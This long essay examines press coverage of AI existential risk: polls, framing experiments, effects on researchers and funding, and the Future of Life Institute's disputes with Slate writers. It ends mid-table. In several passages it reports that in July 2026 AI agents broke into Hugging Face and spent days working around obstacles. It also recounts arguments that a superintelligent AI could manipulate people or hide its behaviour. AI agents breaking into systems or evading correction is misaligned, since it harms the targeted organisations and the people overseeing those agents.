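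Cumhuriyet also reported that about half of the respondents thought AI executives believed their own warnings about extinction, while 26% agreed with critics who see such warnings as marketing.

Support for stopping AI development depends a good deal on the alternatives a pollster offers. In the Politico poll, 48% wanted a pause and 31% wanted development to continue. Quinnipiac offered four options, and only 30% chose to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47% chose to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* also found that Americans wanted to slow development without stopping it. In October, Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reported an AP-NORC poll in which 64% thought so. "Half of Americans want a pause" is accurate for the Politico poll, but many of those people might have preferred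 a slowdown if Politico had offered one.

Only one of these results can be compared with one from before the news wave. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 53% thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from its March poll. A summer of hacking incidents and three weeks of warnings about extinction therefore seem to have had little effect on people's expectations for their own lives. The comparison doesn't show whether fear of extinction rose, because someone can find a chatbot useful and still fear later AI systems.

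When Quinnipiac asked respondents which concerned them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own. Much of the September coverage was about loss of control, so the public evidently had not simply adopted the press's emphasis.

### Frightening pictures and frightening words

Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021), in *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, tested the complaint about Terminator pictures on 1,936 American adults. Their experiment ran in March 2020 as part of a nationally representative online survey. Each participant read a definition of AI and saw one of four pictures:

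- no picture
- an Amazon smart speaker and the Siri logo
- two friendly-looking household robots
- the Skynet logo with a Terminator, and Ultron, the villain of a Marvel film.

The researchers also divided participants into four groups. One read that AI could improve lives and solve many of the world's problems. Another read that it would disrupt lives and "could spell the end of humanity". A third read both statements, and a fourth read neither. Everyone then answered three questions, about developing AI, funding research on it and banning it. The researchers combined the answers into a score from 0 to 4 for support for AI.

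Support averaged 2.59 among people who read the hopeful text and 2.41 among those who read the frightening one, and neither differed significantly from the 2.50 among people who read no such text. The pictures made no clear difference by themselves but mattered slightly in combination with the text. Support was highest, at 2.70, when the hopeful text appeared with the smart speaker and Siri, and lowest, at 2.22, when the frightening text appeared with Skynet and Ultron. Those were the extremes among 16 groups of about 120 people each, so chance probably accounts for some of the gap.

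A picture of a killer robot above a calm article may therefore do less damage than critics assume, while one above a frightening article may reinforce it. But the experiment used texts only one sentence long and predates ChatGPT. It also measured support for AI, whereas the main complaint about robot pictures is that they give people false ideas, such as that AI needs a body to be dangerous. A reader could pick up that idea without changing their mind about research funding.

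The definition that every participant read may also have blurred the comparison. It included the phrase "computers being able to think for themselves", so even the group with no picture and no extra text read a little science fiction.

Wording can correct false ideas too. The FrameWorks Institute's *Methods Supplement Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) describes a test of several short definitions. The two best ones helped people understand that AI detects patterns in data and made them less likely to focus on AI as sentient or conscious. Only 21% of participants said their understanding of AI had changed. This is the closest any of these researchers came to testing the errors that critics complain about, but none of them gave one group an accurate news story about AGI and another group an inaccurate version, then compared what the groups believed.

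### Why worried people may not act

Campaigners want the public to act, not just to express concern in surveys. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, asked 1,063 Americans which messages would make them most likely to do something about AI, such as signing a petition or contacting a politician. They wrote three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. In each of 15 rounds, participants saw four messages and picked the strongest and the weakest.

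Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Existential risk came last overall. In the abstract, the researchers call it the weakest theme "across all demographics", but in the results section it ranks fourth of the six among people aged 18 to 24. The researchers want governments to reduce catastrophic risks as well as everyday ones, so they had no obvious reason to want existential risk to rank last.

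They offer three psychological explanations: people avoid thinking about death, they underestimate exponential growth, and they pay less attention to dangers unlike anything in their own lives. All three are plausible, but the researchers acknowledge having no direct experimental evidence that these explanations apply to AI.

A forced choice is also limited as evidence, because some theme has to come last even if people find all six persuasive. The result shows that extinction messages appealed less than messages about jobs, but not that they put people off or had no effect. Each theme had only three messages, so one bad sentence could lower its average a lot. This happened with mental health, where a line about AI being a good therapist pulled down the average.

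For her master's dissertation at Oxford, Johanna ran an experiment to test whether reading about the danger has any effect, and she posted the results on the Effective Altruism Forum. She randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to one of three groups that each read a different article about catastrophic AI risk. One article was frightening, one was hopeful about solutions, and one moved from fear to hope.

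The frightening article raised people's estimates of the risk the most. Among its readers, 9% rated the existential risk "extremely high", compared with 2% in the control group. But readers also found that article less credible, which limited its effect. An editor who makes a story more frightening may therefore lose some of the readers' trust.

All three articles increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI. Average support was highest among readers of the hopeful one, but the differences between the three were not statistically significant. An automatically generated summary beneath the post nevertheless stated that the hopeful appeal "creates greater support". The frightening article increased support for a six-month pause in development the most. The frightening and hopeful articles also made people slightly more likely to say they would read more about the risk or talk to someone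 about it.

Johanna warns that her study is "highly imperfect" and that she tested too many things without firm hypotheses. She also used only one article for each tone, so some other difference between the articles could explain the results.

These findings are more compatible than they first appear. Hoes and Gilardi's participants rated existential risks higher after reading about them, but still considered present harms more likely. Someone with those views would tell Quinnipiac they were worried and still choose the message about jobs over the one about extinction. Telling a pollster that you support regulation also takes little effort, whereas writing to a politician takes an evening, which people will probably spend on whatever worries them most. In June 2025, Trippenbach's organisation, the Seismic Foundation, surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries, and respondents ranked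 AI below war, climate change, unemployment and mental health as a problem.

The message test dates from October 2025, before AI agents had attacked a real company. Trippenbach and colleagues argued that extinction was too remote from people's experience to move them, and it may seem less remote now. But their focus groups suggest that even the most popular theme may not produce much action. People cared a great deal about losing their jobs to AI, but they rarely saw it as a political matter and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

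## What coverage does to researchers

Researchers complain that poor coverage harms their work as well as misleading the public. Some say it scares away funders, pulls research towards fashionable topics or makes safety research look silly, while others think alarm has helped safety research. Most of the evidence comes from asking researchers about these effects, and their answers show how they feel about the coverage. Establishing whether it changed grants, research topics or careers would require records of them.

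### Frightening stories and research funding

Ariel Conn of the Future of Life Institute has argued that stories which put the public off AI make it harder for researchers to raise money. The Royal Society claimed more vaguely, in *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter* (December 2018), that exaggerated hopes and fears could have significant consequences for research and its funding. The report drew on the opinions of more than 150 experts at four workshops and did not measure funding.

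The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that Americans saw AI scientists more negatively than climate scientists or scientists in general, mainly because people thought AI research was causing unintended consequences. These views did not improve significantly between 2024 and 2025. But the finding doesn't show that news coverage caused these negative views, or that they led anyone to lose a grant.

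Zachary Lipton's *The AI Misinformation Epidemic*, one of the best-known complaints about AI coverage, does not support the funding claim. Lipton wrote it for the blog Approximately Correct in the spring of 2017, while finishing a doctorate in machine learning. He said that funding agencies, universities and industry had "an enormous appetite" for machine learning research. He argued that the public wanted far more stories about AI than competent people could write, and that opportunists had filled the gap. In his experience, articles about deep learning, the technique behind most modern AI, drew about ten times as many readers as other articles on data science. He feared that misinformed voters and politicians would be unable to regulate AI sensibly.

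Alarming coverage of AI has not stopped investment in it. Two years after newspapers covered warnings from Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking, InfoQ's *The AI Misinformation Epidemic* (2017) quoted an investor who said that having machine learning or blockchain in a business multiplied its valuation by two to five. In September 2018, when Lipton warned a conference that it was getting harder to tell real advances from "snake oil", MIT Technology Review (2018) reported that billions of dollars were going into AI start-ups and projects at large companies. Serazio noted that hundreds of billions more followed the pause letter of 2023.

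Frightening stories do not appear to make funding for AI research fall, but they could still slow its growth. Suppose that grants would have risen from $100 million to $300 million without those stories, but rose to only $250 million with them. A chart would show funding growing to two and a half times its earlier level, even though the stories had cost researchers $50 million.

The timing of coverage and investment can't show whether coverage affects funding, because the same events often produce both. ChatGPT, for example, impressed investors and alarmed some scientists within the same few months. Funding also leads to coverage, since well-funded companies make more announcements. And investment in companies is a poor guide to how university researchers are faring, because they could lose public grants while private spending rose.

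### Do researchers follow the hype?

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, published a report on the future of the field in March 2025. A panel of 24 researchers wrote it, and 475 others answered a survey, according to AIhub's *Report on the Future of AI Research* (2025). The chapter on hype, *AI Perception vs. Reality*, which the roboticist Rodney Brooks chaired, reports that 79% of respondents did not think the current perception of AI's capabilities matched reality. It also reports that 90% agreed the mismatch was hindering research, including 74% who said that hype drove research directions, 12% who said that theoretical work was suffering, and 4% who said that fewer students were interested in academic research.

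Only 36% of the respondents, about 171 people, chose to answer this part of the survey. The 74% is therefore about 127 people, roughly a quarter of everyone who took part. People who are annoyed by hype were probably more likely to choose questions about it, and the chapter warns of this bias. The question was also leading, because it asked how the mismatch was hindering research, which assumes that it was.

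"Hype" is also broader than press coverage. A researcher might switch to language models because of a newspaper article, but also because companies are hiring, a funding agency has announced a new programme, or the models have started to work. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), the University College London survey of AI researchers, points to industry as another possible influence. A majority of respondents agreed that the technology industry played too big a role in setting research priorities. Neither survey examined what researchers worked on before and after a wave of coverage.

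O'Donovan's team also asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The team sorted 3,718 written answers into categories, and one answer could count in up to three. These are the most common category and the ones closest to the subject of AGI risk and its coverage:

| Main worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Public understanding of AI | 5.4% |
| Hype | 5.1% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
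| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Advanced AI | 2.0% |
| Safety, unspecified | 1.6% |
| Disempowerment | 1.0% |

At most about one in ten answers named hype or public misunderstanding. Some of those mentioned exaggerated fear as well as exaggerated promise. One respondent complained that people either overhype AI "or else see it as an evil in and of itself".

Whether researchers see hype as a problem depends partly on what they expect from AI. Among those who did not think AGI was inevitable, 10% named hype as their main worry, compared with 2% of those who did. The first group might see a story predicting AGI within five years as hype, while the second might see it as ordinary news. Among researchers in companies, 7% named hype, compared with 4% of those elsewhere.

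*Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, an article by Karanam and one of the team's own, answers "Our survey suggests not", which goes too far. Respondents could name only one main worry, so those who feared extinction but worried more about fraud would not be counted under existential risk. The separate categories for alignment, advanced AI, safety and disempowerment could also include people who fear losing control of AI. Adding these categories to existential risk gives up to 12%, though some of those answers may have nothing to do with AGI. The result is compatible with the 2023 survey by AI Impacts, in which at least 38% of researchers saw a 10% chance or more of an outcome as bad as extinction.

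The London survey is large, but the 4,260 responses it analysed came from only about 4% of the 99,516 authors of AI papers the team wrote to in June 2024. The paper's response rate of 7.6% matches the number who started the survey, not the number who finished. Busy senior researchers may be missing. Margaret Mitchell told Scientific American that she hadn't replied to the AI Impacts survey because she generally ignores strangers who email to ask her for more work. The answers are also old for a fast-moving subject. Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025) noted that the survey predated reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step.

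Another finding may help explain why researchers blame the press. The UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Visions, values, voices* (2025), the first report on the survey, found that researchers tended to hold a "deficit model" of the public, the belief that people mistrust a technology because they don't understand it. Someone who believes this will suspect that better articles would make the public trust it more. O'Donovan and colleagues point out that social research has found the deficit model flawed.

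### The fear of another AI winter

Brooks's chapter also warns that hype can lead to an "AI winter", a period when funding for the field dries up. It cites the historian Thomas Haigh, who concluded that the bursting of a hype bubble triggered the winter of the late 1980s. The Royal Society's report draws a similar lesson from nuclear power. Lewis Strauss, head of the American atomic agency, promised electricity "too cheap to meter" in 1954, and critics were still quoting him decades later.

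The AI winters are the best evidence that inflated expectations can hurt researchers, because researchers did lose funding. They are weaker evidence that newspapers were to blame. According to *AI Perception vs. Reality*, earlier hype stayed mostly within academic conferences, papers and scientific magazines. This understates the newspapers' role, as the coverage of ENIAC and the perceptron shows. Still, if scientists' promises to each other and to their funders were enough to cause a winter, more careful newspapers might not have prevented it.

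The chapter also mentions that the research company Gartner estimated in November 2024 that hype about generative AI had just passed its peak. No collapse had followed almost two years later, when OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public. A later collapse would not prove that the press was responsible, because investors also lose money when a product costs too much to run or customers don't want it.

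### Do caricatures drive researchers away?

Kelsey Piper's complaint that science fiction makes AI risk seem ridiculous could apply to researchers as well as the public. A computer scientist who mostly hears about the subject through stories of robot uprisings might reject it without reading the argument. Lipton, whose post says he was tired of people asking him about the Singularity, may be an example. He called the idea, a predicted moment when technology transforms civilisation, "quasi-religious". One reader replied that critics lump all such ideas together and ridicule the silliest version. But Lipton may have had good reasons for rejecting the idea, and his post doesn't show that news stories formed his opinion.

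Most researchers don't seem to dismiss safety work. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a survey of machine-learning researchers, found that 68% wanted the field to give AI safety a higher priority. But the survey defined safety broadly, so a researcher could be among the 68% for wanting more reliable driverless cars and still think that fear of extinction is absurd. The figure also doesn't show whether newspaper pictures of the Terminator affected researchers' support for safety work.

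A related claim is that researchers avoid reporters because they expect to be misrepresented. Nielsen says that many computer scientists and technologists in industry complain privately that coverage is relentlessly negative and obsessed with "killer robots". He contrasts this with a review of 30 studies, most of which described the coverage as largely positive. People may remember the most annoying articles about their field better than the typical ones.

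The Future of Life Institute's closed meeting in Puerto Rico in 2015 is one clear case of researchers avoiding the press. British reporters in 2018 quoted more people from industry than from universities, but this could easily be because they were writing about products and called the companies that made them. Brooks worries in his chapter that experienced researchers are "left out of the conversations", which suggests some would like more calls from reporters.

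Interviews could help show how often researchers turn reporters down, and why. Gallagher, Avgoustopoulos and colleagues (2025) interviewed 108 machine-learning researchers about explaining their work, including difficulties such as dealing with hype, for *The challenges and writing practices of communicating artificial intelligence and machine learning*. However, people who agree to an interview about communication are probably less likely than their colleagues to avoid reporters.

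Researchers who do talk to the press can unintentionally cause misunderstandings. *NLP Meets the World* (2025), a paper about explaining language technology to the public, points out that specialists use "read", "learn" and "predict" without implying that a machine thinks, but other people may take the words to mean that it does. Arthur Samuel was already using "learning" in 1959 for programs that played checkers.

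Some researchers want to answer bad coverage collectively. In the survey for Brooks's chapter, 78% supported an effort by the field to fact-check claims about AI, and 74% wanted public debates with recordings that anyone could watch. The society has since recorded a discussion of the subject, which AIhub's *AAAI presidential panel* (2026) announced that January.

### Alarm as a source of money and recruits

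Frightening coverage might also help safety research by persuading donors to fund it and students to take it up. According to the Royal Society's report, some people at the workshop thought that public fear had helped to make safety part of the nuclear industry's culture. The report suggests that fear of AI could likewise lead researchers and regulators to consider safety early. The claim about nuclear power is a judgement by people who knew the industry, and nuclear engineers also had real accidents to learn from, including the Windscale fire of 1957.

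The best example in AI of a possible effect of press coverage on research funding is Musk's gift to AI safety research in January 2015, which came within weeks of a burst of alarming headlines. Those headlines were partly about Musk's own fears, so they can hardly have caused them. At most, the coverage may have encouraged him to give when he did. Any increase in safety funding after 2023 would be just as hard to attribute to coverage, since donors could try ChatGPT for themselves.

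The evidence on recruits is more indirect. *What AI researchers read* reports interviews with 20 AI researchers in Britain, whose leisure reading had influenced some of their choices of career and research topic. If novels can influence these choices, alarming news stories might too. But the study was a small pilot, and people are not always good at identifying what led them to a career.

### Studies that could give better evidence

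The evidence on how coverage affects researchers is much weaker than the evidence on how it affects the public. Hoes and Gilardi compared people who had read different headlines, but none of the work on researchers described here compares those who saw a story with similar colleagues who didn't.

To test the claims about caricature, a team could recruit 3,000 published machine-learning researchers and divide them at random into three equal groups. One group would read an accurate news story about a real safety paper, another would read the same story with an exaggerated headline and a picture of the Terminator, and the third would read about something unrelated. Everyone would then read the paper's abstract, rate its quality and say whether they would consider working on the problem. A week later, each would receive a real invitation to discuss their own research with a reporter, so the team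 could record their behavior as well as their stated views.

If about half of each group accepted the invitation, the difference between two groups would have a margin of error of about 4 points. The team would have to invite about 70,000 people if it got usable responses at the same rate as the London survey. That survey didn't pay participants, so offering payment might reduce the number.

Researchers can't randomly assign newspaper coverage to a grant agency, so they would need another way to estimate its effect on funding. They could compare a topic that suddenly received alarming coverage with a similar one that didn't. If the success rate for grant applications rose from 20% to 26% on the first topic and from 20% to 24% on the second, the estimated effect of the coverage would be the difference between the two increases, or 2 percentage points. The same method would work for counts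 of new papers or doctoral students.

The calculation assumes that the two topics would have changed by the same amount without the coverage, so the coverage should not coincide with a technical advance that affected one more than the other. Coverage of the March 2023 pause letter would be a poor choice because OpenAI released GPT-4 that month.

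## The Future of Life Institute's criticism of the press

The Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 pause letter, has complained for about ten years that journalists misreport AI risk. The physicist Max Tegmark and several colleagues founded it in 2014. In its podcast notes, the institute describes its work as grants, public education, and advocacy to governments and the United Nations. Its subjects include nuclear weapons and biotechnology as well as AI. It set out its complaints about the press in two texts, a list of myths about advanced AI and an attack on two essays in the online magazine Slate.

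### The list of myths

Tegmark made the list for a talk at EA Global, a conference of the effective altruism movement, according to a newsletter from the Future of Life Institute. The list is undated, but Tegmark probably wrote it in 2016, because the newsletter also mentions a "recent" United Nations decision on autonomous weapons that the institute's *FLI 2016 Annual Report* (2017) includes in its review of the year. The reading list at the end includes talks from a 2017 conference, so someone added to it later.

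The Future of Life Institute's *The Top Myths About Advanced AI* begins with two myths about when superhuman AI will arrive. The first is that it will certainly arrive this century. In response, Tegmark quotes the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth project, in which researchers said they thought ten men could make a significant advance in two months on problems such as getting machines to use language. The second myth is that superhuman AI certainly won't arrive this century. Tegmark responds that the physicist Ernest Rutherford called nuclear energy "moonshine" in 1933, less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard thought of the chain reaction. These anecdotes show only that experts can be wrong in either direction. Tegmark also cites better evidence, a poll of AI researchers at the institute's 2015 meeting in Puerto Rico. Their median date for human-level AI was 2045, but some guessed hundreds of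 years or more.

Tegmark rejects the idea that only luddites worry about AI. When Stuart Russell, co-author of the field's standard textbook, mentioned this idea in Puerto Rico, the audience laughed. Tegmark also denies that safety research is hugely controversial. He argues that people can support a modest amount of research without expecting a disaster, just as they insure their homes without expecting a fire.

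Tegmark suspects that the press makes the two camps seem further apart than they are, because "fear sells". A sceptic who knows Bill Gates only from a British tabloid may think Gates expects superintelligence soon. Someone worried about AI who knows only that Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher, joked about overpopulation on Mars may think Ng doesn't care about safety. This is plausible, but Tegmark cites no evidence that anyone made either mistake. Some of the disagreement was also real, and better quotations would not have resolved it. In January 2024 the newsletter of Ng's company carried *The World Needs More Intelligence* (2024), a letter complaining that large businesses and individuals had gone "to the media and governments" to spread the message that AI was scary and impossible to control.

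The word "myth" can make a disputed opinion look like a mistake. In June 2016 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, published its own list of AI myths, which included the claim that AI is going to kill us. The foundation feared that such myths would hold back the technology and the economy (ITIF 2016). It would be a mistake to be certain that AI will kill everyone, but whether AI is dangerous is an open question.

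### Consciousness, evil and robots

The longest part of Tegmark's list begins with the headline "Stephen Hawking warns that rise of robots may be disastrous for mankind". He writes that such articles typically carry a picture of an armed robot and suggest that robots will kill people because they have become conscious or evil. He finds up to three misconceptions in this scenario.

The first misconception is that the risk depends on AI being conscious. A driverless car that hits you does the same harm whether or not it has experiences. The second is that the danger comes from malice. People building a hydroelectric dam will flood an anthill that is in the way even if they don't hate ants, and a very capable AI with the wrong goal could treat people similarly. The third is that AI needs a robot body to be dangerous. Tegmark thinks an internet connection would be enough, because a superintelligent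 system could make money on the financial markets and pay or manipulate people to act on its behalf.

Tegmark uses the example of a heat-seeking missile to answer some sceptics' claim that a machine can't have goals. He argues that the simplest explanation of the missile's movements is that it has the goal of hitting a target, and that a person it was chasing would not feel safer knowing it had no sense of purpose.

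Tegmark's missile example is a good answer to the claim that goals require feelings, but it isn't enough to establish his conclusion. A missile doesn't gather resources or resist being switched off. To show that an advanced AI would do these things, he needs the instrumental convergence thesis, which Thorstad and others dispute.

He is also slightly unfair to the headline, which mentions robots but not consciousness or evil, and keeps the word "may". He says the other two ideas appear in the articles beneath such headlines, but doesn't quote any of those articles. He says AI researchers don't worry about this scenario, although Bareis and colleagues found that a considerable share of academic papers on existential risk tied the danger to conscious machines.

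Other researchers made the same complaint. In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, Dafoe and Russell (2016) objected to "misrepresentations in the media" and wrote that the risk did not depend on machines becoming conscious and malevolent. The psychologist Steven Pinker had argued that AI dystopias assume clever robots would want to depose their masters. A safety researcher quoted in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists wished someone would tell Pinker to read anything on the subject "that isn't a news story". The researcher was guessing that Pinker got the idea from the news. If so, press coverage had led a prominent sceptic to refute the wrong argument.

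### How the list has aged

One entry in the list is now out of date. Tegmark called it a myth that people who worry about AI think superhuman AI is only a few years away, and wrote that most of those on record expected it to take at least decades. By 2026, prominent people who feared AI, such as Jacob Coxon and Daniel Kokotajlo, were warning about the next few years. A reporter who relied on the list today could mistake a true statement for a myth.

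The entry was probably accurate when Tegmark wrote it, but forecasts have since changed. The Future of Life Institute still has the list on its site, above a note that it now employs more than 35 people, so readers could easily mistake it for a description of current opinion. A date at the top of the list would help prevent this.

The entry about robots has held up much better. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face over computer networks, which supports Tegmark's point that software can do harm without a robot body. The break-in does not support his more ambitious examples, such as developing weapons that people cannot understand.

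The comparison with home insurance suited a request for research money better than it suits the institute's later campaigns. If a family has a 1% chance of losing a $300,000 house to fire this year, the expected loss is $3,000. A premium of about that much makes sense, but one of $30,000 would be hard to justify. A pause in training the most powerful models would cost far more than a modest research programme, so somebody who thinks the risk is merely "non-negligible" could support the research and oppose the pause. Campaigners can reply that extinction is a much greater loss than a house, but they would then be arguing about how much to spend on reducing the risk, and the comparison was supposed to make that argument unnecessary.

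### The two essays in Slate

In April 2016 the science writer Michael Chorost and the writer Adam Elkus each published an essay on AI in Slate's Future Tense series. Ariel Conn, who handled the institute's media relations, replied on 26 April with *When AI Journalism Goes Bad*, which called the essays "full of inaccuracies" about AI safety and the people who study it (Conn, 2016).

Neither essay was a news report or a scare story. New America's page for Elkus's *How to Be Good* (2016) labels it "Article/Op-Ed". Chorost thought AI was unlikely to threaten humanity, while Elkus thought computer scientists were neglecting the question of whose values a machine should follow. Slate had published the alarming side too, in an extract from Nick Bostrom's book headlined "You Should Be Terrified of Superintelligent Machines" (linked in the post *Artificial Intelligence as an existential threat*, 2014).

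Chorost argued that an AI could threaten humanity only if it wanted something, and that wanting requires feelings, which computers don't have. SelfAwarePatterns' *Let artificial intelligence evolve?* (2016), a blog post that quotes the essay at length, gives his example, in which an AI would have to want both to cover the Earth in solar panels and to overcome resistance. He also proposed producing machines with feelings by letting robots compete in an environment that destroyed the ineffective ones, and he expected the robots to develop moral intuitions as they evolved.

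Conn replied that AlphaGo wins at Go without any emotional attachment to winning, and that a robot will go round an obstacle in its path if its programmers have made reaching the destination the priority. Conn added that a superintelligent system that faced punishment might learn to hide its behaviour instead of improving it, and that even if evolving machines eventually became moral, people would first have to survive the violent early stages.

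These are reasonable objections, but none of them shows that Chorost got a fact wrong or misquoted a source. Conn was disputing his philosophy and predictions, and calling these disagreements "inaccuracies" was a mistake. The argument about wanting persisted, and Shermer (2017), a well-known sceptic, used Chorost's version of it the following year.

Later events count against Chorost. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents spent days working around obstacles, so either they had feelings that nobody has detected or a system can act independently without feelings. Conn replied that what an AI wants depends on what it is "programmed to do", but much of the worry about misalignment is that training may give a system a goal nobody programmed. The SelfAwarePatterns blogger agreed with Chorost that an AI without wants would have no motive to take over the world, but opposed his plan to evolve robots with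 wants, which the blogger thought could produce something with the morality of a shark.

### What Elkus did to a quotation

Conn's case against Elkus is much stronger. Elkus took Russell's views from a single interview, Quanta Magazine's *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer* (2015). When the interviewer asked about differences in human values, Russell began, "That's an intrinsic problem." He continued that "you could say" machines should lean towards doing nothing where values conflict, and added, "That might be difficult."

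Elkus cut all three of those phrases. In the full text of the essay in Slate (2016), he introduced what was left with "Not to fear, Russell counters." Brackets and dots showed that he had shortened the quotation, but readers could not tell that he had removed Russell's doubts. Russell seemed confident that the answer was easy, when he had named the problem, mentioned a possible answer and pointed out its difficulty. The essay was an opinion piece, but misstating Russell's view was still an error.

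Conn complained of "snippets" out of context but did not mention these cuts, which would have been her best evidence. She pointed instead to a talk at CERN, the physics laboratory, in which Russell listed differences between individuals and cultures among the "obvious difficulties". She was right that Elkus had given Russell a position he didn't hold. Her claim that Elkus "essentially fabricates" it goes beyond the evidence, because Elkus could have read Russell carelessly.

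She also misstated Elkus twice. Elkus had asked whether a machine that learns from films could learn about American race relations from *The Birth of a Nation*, which glorifies the Ku Klux Klan. Conn accused him of suggesting that the machine would learn "only from one movie". He didn't write "only", and his point was that a culture's films contain its prejudices. She gave a good answer, that a machine could also study reviews and how audiences' reactions changed over time, though somebody would still have to decide which reactions it should learn from.

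Elkus had also asked what gives "Western, well-off, white male cisgender scientists" the right to determine a machine's values, and whether everyone should have a say. Conn took this to mean that Russell had "no right to be working on the problem", but Elkus was asking who should choose the values, not who may do the research. His question and his advice that Russell should brush up on the history of AI were needlessly personal, but Conn misread the question while trying to correct his misrepresentation of other people's views.

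The institute also republished a fairer reply to Elkus, *Too smart for our own good?*, by Matt Scherer, who wrote the blog Law and AI. Scherer called Elkus's account of Russell's views a straw man but agreed with some of Elkus's points. He wrote that few values are universal and that the people who attend AI safety conferences are hardly a cross-section of humanity. He thought Russell and Elkus disagreed less than Elkus supposed. Someone who read only Conn would know that Elkus had treated Russell badly, but might not realise that Elkus's main question was still open.

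Two days after Elkus's essay, Slate published *Digital Genies* (Brogan, 2016), an interview with Russell by a different writer. According to a summary of the interview, Russell explained that a machine should treat its knowledge of human values as uncertain, so that people can correct it, and should act only when it has good evidence that one action is better than another. Conn thought the interview was reasonably good, but added that scientists rarely get a chance to defend themselves.

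Russell has had several of his objections printed. He and Allan Dafoe replied to the computer scientist Oren Etzioni in MIT Technology Review, which printed Etzioni's response underneath. Years later, Gardels wrote in *Human-Compatible AI*, published in Noema, the magazine he edits, that Russell considered one of his essays an oversimplified straw man of alignment research. But Russell is one of the best-known people in the field, and a doctoral student misquoted by a columnist would probably find it much harder to get a reply into print.

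### Terminator pictures and the institute's own films

In his list, Tegmark also mocks journalists who illustrate their articles with "metal monsters" with shiny red eyes. He sympathises with Rodney Brooks and other roboticists who feel that tabloids have demonised them. Slate's *If Silicon Valley Types Are Scared of A.I., Should We Be?* (2017) recalls that broadsheets, too, illustrated such warnings with the Terminator "as often as not". Emilia Javorsky remembers the early coverage of the institute's work similarly. Both accounts are impressions, however, and in the German count only a small share of AI pictures showed robots. Tegmark himself appeared in Scientific American's *Max Tegmark on the Threat of a Robot Takeover*, which ran beneath a picture of a robot arm.

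Russell refuses interviews until the outlet promises not to use a Terminator picture. Fortson reports this in the New Zealand Herald and finds it "a tad ironic", because Russell and the institute released the short film *Slaughterbots* in 2017. In the film, swarms of palm-sized drones with explosive charges hunt down student protesters and congressmen.

The film is consistent with the list of myths, since its drones don't rebel or become conscious, and people could build such weapons without AGI. But the institute used frightening pictures of killer machines to win attention for a cause, much as it accuses newspapers of doing to win readers. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI 2017 Annual Report* (2018) includes a count of articles about the film and notes that major news outlets mentioned the institute every month.

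The reading list beneath the myths has a similar problem. It recommends articles headlined "Artificial Intelligence could kill us all" and "What Happens When Artificial Intelligence Turns On Us?", as well as a book with a Terminator scenario that the list calls "more plausible than the movie version". A journalist who consults the page for guidance will find examples of the style it condemns with no comment on them, although a good article can have a lurid headline, usually written by an editor.

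The institute has also encouraged hopeful stories. In an essay for NPR, Tegmark (2017) complained that people's visions of the future, "From The Terminator to The Hunger Games", were almost all dystopian. He compared humanity to a student who, when asked about her future, says she might be in a cancer ward or in jail. In 2022 the institute ran a competition for hopeful descriptions of a world with AGI. Hilden describes a broader movement of AI experts who want writers to imagine futures in which algorithms don't destroy the planet. Such stories may help people decide what they want from AI, but newspapers should not present them, or frightening ones, as forecasts.

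### A campaigner in the news

The BBC wrongly presented the 2015 open letter, which proposed research, as a pledge to rein in AI. Eight years later the institute did ask developers to hold back, in a letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. The letter specified that it did not mean a pause in AI development in general. A headline such as "Experts call for a halt to AI" would omit this limit, which Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Future of Life Institute* keeps by describing "a six-month halt on training advanced AI systems".

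Journalists also had less need to add alarm than in 2015. The pause letter itself raised the possibility of "nonhuman minds" replacing people, so stories that led with that possibility quoted the institute accurately.

Many headlines named Elon Musk first among the signatories. Reporters should also have told readers that he had financed research grants from the institute, as GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) records. By 2021 the institute had an endowment of $665.8 million, according to Longterm Wiki. An organisation with that much money is a political actor in its own right, and reporters should cover it as one.

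The institute measures its success partly by press attention. In its report for 2016, it wrote that the media often cited its open letters and that the letters had helped make AI safety a mainstream research topic. It therefore has a reason to want coverage of the risk as well as accurate coverage. Whatever its motives, its complaints are easy to check, for example by comparing Elkus's quotation with the Quanta interview.

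The institute's claims about public opinion need more care. Its October 2025 survey, listed among the recent posts beneath Conn's article, reported that three-quarters of American adults want strong regulation of AI development, like that of pharmaceuticals, rather than industry "self-regulation". In February 2026 Tegmark urged lawmakers to turn "overwhelmingly popular red lines" into law. As with the polls of September 2026, support for restrictions can depend heavily on the alternatives respondents are given, so a reporter who uses the institute's figure should name the institute and print the question.

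## Checklists, style rules, training and funding for reporters

The Future of Life Institute mostly complained about articles after they appeared. Others have tried to change how newsrooms produce them by giving reporters a list of faults to look for, a rule about wording, a training course or a salary.

### Eighteen pitfalls

Kapoor and Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, published their checklist in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT appeared. They had analysed more than 50 articles about AI from the New York Times, CNN, the Financial Times, TechCrunch and VentureBeat, and sorted the recurring faults into four groups.

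| Group | Pitfalls |
|---|---|
| Flawed comparisons with people | 1. describing AI as acting independently; 2. pictures of robots; 3. comparisons with human intelligence; 4. comparisons with human skills |
| Exaggerated, false or untestable claims | 5. hyperbole; 6. uncritical comparisons with, say, the industrial revolution; 7. unjustified predictions; 8. false claims about what a tool can do; 9. misreporting a study; 10. grand words for ordinary operations |
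| Self-interested sources | 11. treating company staff as neutral; 12. repeating publicity material |
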